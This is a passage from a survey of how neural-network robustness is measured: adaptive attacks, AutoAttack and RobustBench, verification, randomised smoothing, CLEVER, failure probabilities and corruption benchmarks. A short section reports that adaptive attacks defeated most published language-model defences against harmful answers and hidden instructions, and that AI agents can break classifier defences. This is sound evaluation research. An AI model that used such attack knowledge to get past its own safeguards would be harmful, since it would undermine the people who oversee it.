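An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of its final details. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test of this kind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether those tests were good enough. They examined 13 defences from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and found every one weaker than published. They reported on every defence they chose, but they chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the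 result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field.

None of the 13 defences required a new kind of attack. One defence combines several networks trained to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. Its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 pixel levels, against attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues gradually improved the attack on the same networks.

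| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| The second attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Most of the published robustness was therefore a product of the step size and the number of steps.

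In other cases the published attack optimised the wrong objective. One defence gives each class its own detector and picks the class with the strongest response. The published attack tried to raise the strongest response among the wrong classes, but this doesn't change the answer if all the responses rise equally. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and raised its response relative to the others. This reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves. Another defence detects adversarial examples by testing how stable the network's scores are under random noise. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. It detected none when the attack matched the scores of an ordinary image from another class and kept them stable under noise.

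Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single attack worked on all 13 defences. Their evidence shows that a fixed attack is not enough, but it doesn't rule out an automatic procedure that adjusts to each defence.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein set a more modest aim, a fixed test that anyone can run without choosing any settings. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress slows. One of these uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on

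(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so large scores can't make its gradient vanish. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them and came within 0.03 points of it for the other. The median drop was about 4 points, but 13 networks dropped by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. AutoAttack also gave lower accuracies than published in all nine tests on randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

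The scores fell by such different amounts that the ranking of methods changed. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at the usual perturbation budget, the two with the highest published scores fell from 68.7% to 36.5% and from 66.9% to 26.9%. Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, which put it ahead of both.

The mix of attacks was important. One network kept 89.5% accuracy under the attack with cross-entropy loss but 0% under the same attack with the new loss. The version with the new loss was the most reliable of the four attacks, and it never left a network's accuracy more than 12 points above the best attack result for that network.

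Some defences appear in both of the 2020 studies, though the networks tested may have differed. One defence lets only the strongest responses in each layer through, so that tiny changes to the input make the output jump. AutoAttack left it with 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack left it with 0.16%. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 18.2% under AutoAttack and 15% under the adaptive attack. With adversarial training, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, leaving 26.3% accuracy compared with 32%. A fixed test can therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of an unusual defence, but an attack designed for a particular defence isn't always stronger. Croce and Hein recommend their AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

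RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard measure, with fixed data sets and budgets. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which accounts for stronger attacks. The leaderboard ranks only fairly conventional networks. It excludes models with random outputs, models whose gradients are generally zero, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction, because AutoAttack is least reliable on them.

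Progress within that family has been slow. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million artificial images and reached 74% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit. The best earlier model on RobustBench scored 71%, and Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44% in Croce and Hein's test. Bartoldson and colleagues note that, for networks of this type, plain projected gradient descent with 40 steps gives scores only about 1 percentage point higher than AutoAttack, a sign that the gradients are not masked. Some of the remaining errors are not failures of the network, because people judge that the perturbed images no longer fit their labels.

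### The path of an attack as a diagnostic

A final accuracy does not show how an attack reached it. If attacks followed recognisably different paths on networks with masked gradients, or on networks that are merely weak, researchers could use those paths to check a robustness score. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step attacks on three small networks with the same architecture, trained to recognise pictures of clothing. Attack budgets are given as fractions of the full pixel range.

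| Training | Accuracy, unmodified | Under attack, budget 0.1 | Under attack, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

At a budget of 0.1, the loss rose in almost the same way in the two adversarially trained networks, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Their scores at that budget were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness because, at a budget of 0.2, one network scores 8.4% and the other 68.2%. But that gap shows only that an attack at one budget doesn't predict the result at a larger one.

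The direction of the gradient is better evidence for his conclusion. Early in the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2, although their scores at the recorded budget differed by just over 2 points. A smooth path therefore doesn't indicate a more robust network. The number of steps before the first misclassification differed most clearly between the networks, but this measure is nearly the same as the score, since an image still classified correctly after every step counts towards robust accuracy. Results from three small networks, none of them tested with AutoAttack, can't settle whether another geometric measure would do better.

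### Defences for language models

Developers try to prevent language models from giving users harmful answers and from following instructions hidden in documents or web pages. Researchers have often tested such defences with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Repeat tests of image classifiers had shown the same pattern.

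Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers are in a worse position with language models than they were with images. For an image classifier, a norm budget and a correct label define exactly what counts as a successful attack. For a language model, there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may write and no precise definition of a harmful answer. Researchers often use a second language model as an automated judge, which also makes mistakes. A defence looks too strong if the judge misses harmful answers, and too weak if it counts useless answers as harmful. In the second case, the measured robustness is no longer even an upper bound on the true robustness.

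Language models might also help with the testing. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark in which an AI agent must defeat published defences for image classifiers without human help. Their agent defeated 75% of the defences written as simple exercises but only 13% of those in the original research code, which rose to 21% with a stronger model. These results weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. However, they date from early 2025 and language models have improved a great deal since then, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

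### Judging a score that comes from an attack

The repeat tests suggest that an adaptive attack matters most for checking a new score when the defence alters its inputs or gradients in an unusual way. For adversarially trained networks without such additions, AutoAttack usually lowered the published figure by only a few points, and a standard test probably gives a score close to the network's true robustness.

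A paper should also state how much computation the attack used and how the score changed with more. For the combined networks, accuracy was still falling after 50 steps, so a score from ten steps was not a reliable measure of their robustness. By contrast, when Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and used ten random starts on the defence with a detector for each class, accuracy fell by only one more point. Robustness should not depend on a low limit on the attacker's computation, since, as Athalye and colleagues note, a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes a second.

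People who had not designed the defence found nearly all of these failures, so a score deserves more trust after an outsider has tried to lower it. Outsiders need the code and the trained network to do this. Only four of the nine defences from 2018 came with complete code, whereas all 13 in the 2020 study had code that was public or available on request. Several researchers never answered Croce and Hein's requests for models, so the 49 networks may be a favourable sample. The testers are a small group, and Carlini took part in all the studies described here except those of Croce and Hein, Bartoldson and colleagues, and Durgule. Croce and Hein's results are therefore a valuable separate check, and they also show that adversarial training holds up under retesting while many of its rivals do not.

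Attacks give only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, so a proof is needed to show how much lower the true value could be. Croce and Hein's test included one network with such a proof. On handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so its robust accuracy on those test images lies between these two figures.

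## Certificates, failure probabilities and other measures

A certificate is a proof that no admissible perturbation of a particular input can change a network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an input without a certificate may still be robust. Suppose a network classifies 45 of 100 test images correctly with a certificate, and an attack makes it err on 40 of the others. Its robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, depending on how many of the remaining 15 images are robust.

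### Exact and relaxed verification

One way to obtain a certificate is to work through the network's own arithmetic. Take a toy network with a single input x, which a perturbation can move anywhere between −1 and 1. Let the score of the correct class exceed that of its only rival by

margin = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The network is correct as long as the margin is positive. An exact method treats the two cases of each ReLU separately. If x is positive, the margin is 1.5 − x, and if x is negative, it is 1.5 + x. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the network is robust here.

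The number of cases can double with every ReLU that a perturbation might switch on or off, so exact methods soon become too slow. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, point out that exact verification is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for large networks is unlikely. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, no exact method had by then worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could represent.

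Relaxed methods replace the true range of each layer's outputs with a larger range that is easier to compute. The simplest kind tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each number. In the toy network, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, so this method's lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The network is robust, but the method can't certify it because it doesn't account for the two outputs never both being 1. A tighter relaxation bounds each ReLU from above with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds always add up to 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which certifies the network.

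The errors accumulate in a deep network because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Developers therefore often train a network to suit the method that will certify it, which can weaken the network. Cohen and colleagues note that one such training method typically drives many of the weights to zero. Memory can also run out. Webb and colleagues, using a related method, could not compute certificates for a small digit classifier at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3 of the pixel range.

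### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues obtained certificates without analysing the network's layers at all. Their method, randomised smoothing, turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify x, one adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel value, many times over, and g returns the class that f gives most often. If f gives this class with a probability p above one half, then no perturbation with an L_2 length below

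R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

To see why, fix a perturbation δ and consider every possible classifier that gives the class with probability p when the noise is centred on x. The one that suffers most when the centre moves to x + δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Cohen and colleagues show this with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests. For this worst classifier, the move lowers the probability of the original class to

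Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ )

This bound stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a perturbation of length 1 leaves a probability of at least 63%, while one of length 1.2 could reduce it to 47%. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size. If only p is known about f, no larger radius can be guaranteed. A longer version of the formula also uses the probability of the second most common class. If that is 0.5% instead of the 1% that the short version allows for, the radius in the example rises to about 1.23.

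The certificate applies only to g, and f may be as fragile as before. It also covers an L_2 ball, which poorly matches the usual L_∞ budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an L_2 length of about 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 guarantees that g's prediction stays the same only for changes of up to about 5 levels. Certifying changes of 8 levels with σ = 0.5 would require f to give the same class to about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

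Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If the network assigns that class to 99,100 of the 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.99. If the bound isn't above one half, the procedure gives no answer. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about ten could be wrong in a test set of 10,000 images.

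Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, and with 10,000 copies the limit is about 3.2σ. In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Classifying an ImageNet image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of images.

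The base network must recognise objects in heavy noise, so its developers train it on noisy images. The smoothed classifier is therefore less accurate on unperturbed images. Cohen and colleagues certified a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs and chose the best noise level for each radius.

| L_2 radius | Accuracy, unperturbed | Certified accuracy at this radius | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
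| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 of the image's 150,528 values by 8 levels each, so these modest guarantees cover only small perturbations. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how researchers went beyond the 2019 results, obtaining larger radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training, and regions of other shapes by changing the noise. It also mentions a series of negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

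Certified and attack-based robust accuracies are comparable only for the same network and perturbation set. The digit classifier in Croce and Hein's test meets this condition, and its two accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. Bartoldson and colleagues reached an attack-based accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8 levels, so this result can't be compared directly with smoothing certificates in the L_2 norm.

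### Lipschitz-based scores and CLEVER

The slope of a network offers another route to a safe distance. Take the margin between the predicted class and a rival, and let L be the steepest slope of this margin anywhere in a region around x. Within that region, the rival can't overtake the predicted class until the input has moved by at least

margin / L

If the margin is 2 and its slope is at most L = 4, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the predicted class. L is hard to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid upper bound on it, but the bound is usually so high that the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful.

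Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate L from samples instead. To compute their score, CLEVER, they measure the length of the gradient at many random points near x. They then fit a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the largest of these lengths and take its upper end as L. The method doesn't require an attack and works on networks as large as those used for ImageNet. Its scores agreed well with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed.

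Goodfellow (2018) replied in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the samples miss the steepest point and suggest a slope of 2 instead of 4, the reported safe distance doubles from 0.5 to 1, and perturbations between those sizes may succeed. His main example is a network that first rounds its inputs, as in some of the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated. The gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, so the network appears flat and receives an excellent score even if its later layers are fragile.

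Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp to answer the objection that CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have. The new function meets this condition, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random samples almost never land on one. He added that gradients can also vanish through unintended rounding errors, because computers store numbers with limited precision, and CLEVER does not detect this.

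Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know how the network processes its inputs and can therefore leave the rounding out of the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. For a randomly chosen rival class, the average score was 0.356 without a defence, 0.262 when each colour value had only 3 bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so the defences no longer inflated the score. All three values were below 0.528, the average length of perturbation that a strong attack needed on the same images.

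This answers the objection when the designers know about the masking step, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It doesn't help with masking that develops unnoticed inside the trained layers, although sampling many points may overcome some of it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a measure of how strongly a network masks its gradients, which could serve as a warning. Without such a warning, CLEVER needs as much expert scrutiny as an attack but is less useful, because a successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, while a CLEVER score proves neither robustness nor fragility.

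### The probability of failure

When perturbations arise by chance, a more natural quantity is how often they cause an error. Webb and colleagues define a function s of the input that is zero or positive exactly when the network fails, for instance the highest wrong score minus the correct one. Their measure is

failure probability = P( s(X) ≥ 0 )

where X is drawn from a stated distribution, such as all perturbed versions of an image within a budget, with equal probability. Probabilistic robustness at that image is one minus this number. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply probability to the inputs as well, and call a network robust if it is robust with at least a stated probability over the inputs it will meet.

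Estimating a very small probability by plain sampling takes too long, so Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting. They draw 10,000 random inputs and keep the 10% with the highest s, which are the closest to failing. They copy these until they have 10,000 again and move each copy randomly, without letting s fall below the lowest value among the inputs they kept. Then they keep the top 10% again. If failures appear after six rounds, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

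They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 safety properties. Exact verification had already shown that the network violated 172 of them. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed 8 of these violations, while splitting found all 172, typically in about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for sampling. The search stops and reports zero if the running estimate drops below a chosen limit, so a result of zero does not prove that the network satisfies the property.

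A classifier can have a tiny failure probability under random noise and still be easy to fool in the worst case. Suppose a linear classifier receives an input that has 3,072 values and lies at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each value has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. This is more than five times the distance to the boundary, but only the component of the noise pointing straight at the boundary affects the answer. That component has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it must reach ten standard deviations to change the answer. The failure probability is therefore Φ(−10), or about 10^-23. Yet a perturbation of length 1.01 straight towards the boundary always changes the answer. If every test input were like this one, the classifier would almost never fail under the noise, but its robust accuracy at an L_2 budget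 of 1.01 would be 0%.

Randomised smoothing connects the two quantities. For this classifier, g gives the same answers as f, and the exact value p = 1 − Φ(−10) gives a radius of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is the true distance to the boundary. But confirming this value by sampling would take about 10^24 noisy copies, and with 100,000 copies the certified radius would be at most 0.38. The guarantee also applies only to g, so if the boundary is curved, f may have adversarial examples much closer than R.

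In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a training goal. An input counts as robust if at most a share ρ of its random perturbations cause an error. Since this share is hard to minimise directly, their algorithm lowers the average loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for an L_∞ budget of 8 levels, with random perturbations drawn uniformly from within it.

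| Training | Accuracy, unperturbed | Images with at least 99% of random perturbations correct | Accuracy under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust, ρ chosen by validation | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The third network is the best of the three under random perturbations and the worst under attack. Its high ordinary accuracy is consistent with a theorem in the same paper. For two normally distributed classes, requiring robustness to all but a fixed share ρ of perturbations reduces accuracy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, provided ρ is above zero. If ρ is zero, the loss doesn't shrink. A perturbation of length ε can move an input towards a flat boundary by as much as ε, but in 3,072 dimensions all but the worst 1% of random perturbations move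 it by less than about 0.042ε, so ignoring that 1% removes nearly all of the difficulty.

The extra nine points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 are a real gain for someone who expects only random noise. On handwritten digits, however, adversarial training gives up almost nothing and also protects against an attacker. Robey and colleagues report 98.5% for their method and 98.3% for adversarial training under the 99% criterion, but 26.0% and 94.5% under attack. Webb and colleagues themselves warn that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the failure probability when a capable adversary is present.

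### Unknown perturbation distributions

A failure probability depends on the distribution of perturbations, and users seldom know how the noise in their application behaves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore consider a whole set of distributions and take the one under which the network does worst:

score = lowest probability of a correct answer over all distributions in the set

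The method searches for this distribution using a mixture of several Gaussians. A small network adjusts their centres, spreads and weights to make the classifier err. The mixture produces coarse noise patterns, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and keeps within the perturbation budget.

On CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly when unperturbed, a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 16 levels stayed correct for 97.2% of uniform random perturbations and 95.3% of Gaussian ones. This fell to 76.3% under the learned distribution and zero under AutoAttack. A network can therefore look much safer under uniform or Gaussian noise than it is under less favourable random noise.

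The method still requires a budget and a set of admissible distributions, and the score depends heavily on that set. Wang and colleagues prove that if the set contains every distribution, the score equals ordinary robust accuracy, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the single worst perturbation. The distribution is learned from images and the network's mistakes on them, without any measurements of real noise, so an engineer would still need evidence about which distributions a particular camera can produce.

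The search may also miss the minimum. The paper proves that noise allowed to depend on the image can do at least as much damage as noise that isn't, because the first category includes the second. But at 16 levels the estimated score was 84.2% for image-dependent noise and 73.3% for image-independent noise, so the image-dependent search must have missed a worse distribution. The ResNet-18's score also varied between 76.3% and 86.4% depending on which helper network supplied image features to the search. These estimates are more conservative than those that assume uniform noise, but like the result of an attack, they can be too high.

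### A comparison of the measures

In 2021, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, that gives an overview of methods for assessing robustness and groups them into statistical, formal and empirical methods. The report does not set a minimum level of robustness for networks. The table below compares the measures by what a user can conclude from them.

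| Measure | What it bounds or estimates | Main assumptions | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Upper bound on robust accuracy | The attack suits the defence | Up to thousands of steps per image | Masked gradients or too few steps make the score too high |
| Exact verification | Robust accuracy itself | Access to the weights; a suitable architecture | Very high; small networks only | The result may not hold for other perturbations |
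| Relaxed verification | Lower bound on robust accuracy | Access to the weights; a suitable architecture | Lower, but often heavy on memory | A loose bound can make a robust network look fragile |
| Randomised smoothing | Lower bound for the smoothed classifier, with stated confidence | Gaussian noise and an L_2 budget, in the standard form | About 100,000 noisy copies per image | The base network has no guarantee |
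| CLEVER | Estimate of a safe distance | Samples reveal the steepest slope | Thousands of gradients per image | Masked gradients make the distance too long |
| Failure probability | Chance of an error under random perturbations | The stated distribution is the real one | Seconds to minutes per input | Adversarial examples can exist even if it is almost zero |
| Learned-distribution score | Estimate of the lowest chance of a correct answer | A budget and a set of distributions | Training an extra model | The search may miss the worst distribution |

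For a network that faces attackers, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are most informative together, because the true robust accuracy lies between them. A wide gap could mean that the attack is weak or that the certificate is loose. For a network that faces only random disturbances, a failure probability is closer to the actual risk, provided that someone has measured the disturbances.

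### Measures as predictors of accuracy on new data

Researchers also want to predict robust generalisation, meaning how well a network trained to resist perturbations will resist them on new data. Possible predictors include slopes, boundary distances and similar properties of the trained network. Large tests of such predictors for ordinary generalisation have been discouraging. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found that none ranked networks correctly in every training setting, although some looked much better when results were averaged across settings. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are also fragile because modest changes to training can alter them while barely affecting the network's accuracy.

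Neither study tested accuracy under attack, and a measure that predicts ordinary accuracy poorly might still predict robust accuracy well. But it would be fair to test any proposed predictor of robustness in the same way. For example, Salvatore and colleagues found a correlation between dimension and robust accuracy by pooling very different networks, which can hide settings where the correlation fails.

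## Comparisons of many models on corrupted and shifted images

Cameras, weather and image compression alter photographs even when there is no attacker. To study the effect, researchers compare many trained networks on the same corrupted or newly collected images.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C, which became the standard test for robustness to corrupted images. They altered ImageNet's validation photographs with 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions.

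For each type of corruption, they compare a network's errors with those of a baseline, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at the five severities / sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruption types, as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by a baseline because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

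The division can change a ranking, as an invented example with only two types of corruption shows.

| | Error, fog | Error, brightness | Plain average | Corruption errors | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 40% | 60% | 100, 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 50% | 40% | 45% | 62.5, 100 | 81 |
| Model B | 64% | 28% | 46% | 80, 70 | 75 |

Model A makes fewer errors than model B but has a worse mCE, because the baseline makes half as many errors on brightness as on fog. Each point of error on brightness therefore counts twice as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. An always-wrong baseline would weight both corruptions equally and rank model A first, so the choice of baseline matters when two networks are close. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average alongside the mCE, which lets readers see such reversals.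 It also notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted roughly by how often they occur in the real world. But the mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruption types equally, so a low score may be a poor measure of robustness for a camera used where it never snows.

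A second measure, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error on ordinary images before dividing, so it compares how much the errors increase.

| Network | Error, ordinary images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

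ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption increases its errors slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two, and that later designs and larger networks had improved it. However, the relative mCE, which measures this increase, favours weak networks because their error rates have less room to rise. AlexNet's can rise by at most 56.5 points before it reaches 100%, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. A fairer comparison would measure a network's loss of accuracy against the usual loss for networks with the same accuracy on uncorrupted images.

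### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define such a measure:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(accuracy on the ordinary test set)

Here β is the accuracy under shift expected of a standard network with the same ordinary accuracy. To find β, they plot the log odds of a correct answer on one test set against the log odds on the other for many standard networks and fit a straight line.

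Suppose that a shift halves these odds for standard networks. A network with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so its expected odds under the shift are 2 to 1, or 67% accuracy. If it scores 67%, its effective robustness is zero. Now suppose a new training method changes its ordinary accuracy to 75% and its accuracy under the shift to 64%. At 75% the odds are 3 to 1, so the expected accuracy under the shift is 60%, and the effective robustness is +4 points. But the network is about 3 points less accurate on the shifted images than before. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and they consider a method useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

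"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports tests of 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 standard ones, 86 with a method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. The conditions included synthetic changes, such as corruptions and projected gradient descent attacks, and natural shifts, which use only unmodified images. The natural test sets include ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

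Among the standard networks, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² = 0.95). Most methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of these shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. For example, a network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.2.

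Effective robustness is meaningful only if models' ordinary and shifted accuracies fall close to a line, which has to be checked for each new shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, also found strong correlations between the two accuracies for satellite images and wildlife photographs, but weaker ones for some synthetic corruptions and for images of tissue from different hospitals. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that more accurate networks do worse under the shift.

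### Adversarial training under other changes

Robustness may not be a single property, so a network that resists attacks may not also do well on corrupted and shifted images. Theory does link resistance to attacks with resistance to random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that moving the nearest adversarial example further away provably makes a network more robust to random noise. The argument does not extend to natural shifts, which norm budgets don't describe.

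A defence that fails against attackers can still make common perturbations less harmful. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test set, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which each photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. They tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that stronger attacks had already defeated. On a smaller version of ImageNet-P, the defence made the network's answer change between frames 41% less often.

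Larger changes give mixed results. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) divided each network's accuracy on changed images by its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-C this ratio was about the same for adversarially trained and standard networks. On ObjectNet, which changes backgrounds and viewpoints, it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. The paper concludes that adversarial training makes networks rely more on cues that merely accompany an object, such as its background. This is plausible, since an attacker limited to small changes can reverse a faint pattern but can't remove a background such as a lawn, which therefore remains a reliable cue during training.

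Taori and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training depended on the shift. For video, they scored each network on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames. On one such test set, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5, so ordinary training would have given higher accuracy. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

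Across networks, robustness to attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = −0.05). Robustness to corruptions was weakly correlated with it (r = 0.24), accounting for about 6% of the variation. These correlations may be low partly because hardly any network had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, view synthetic tests more favourably. They collected four data sets with real changes in style, blur, location and camera operation, and found that larger networks and training on artificially altered images could improve accuracy on some of them. These methods helped with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with changes in geography, and no method helped with every change. Both groups' results are evidence against treating robustness as one property. The groups disagree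 mainly because they tested different shifts.

*RobustBench* (2020) reports that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on shifted versions of it, so the ranking of defences against attacks stayed at least partly the same under shift.

### Adversarial scores and chance errors

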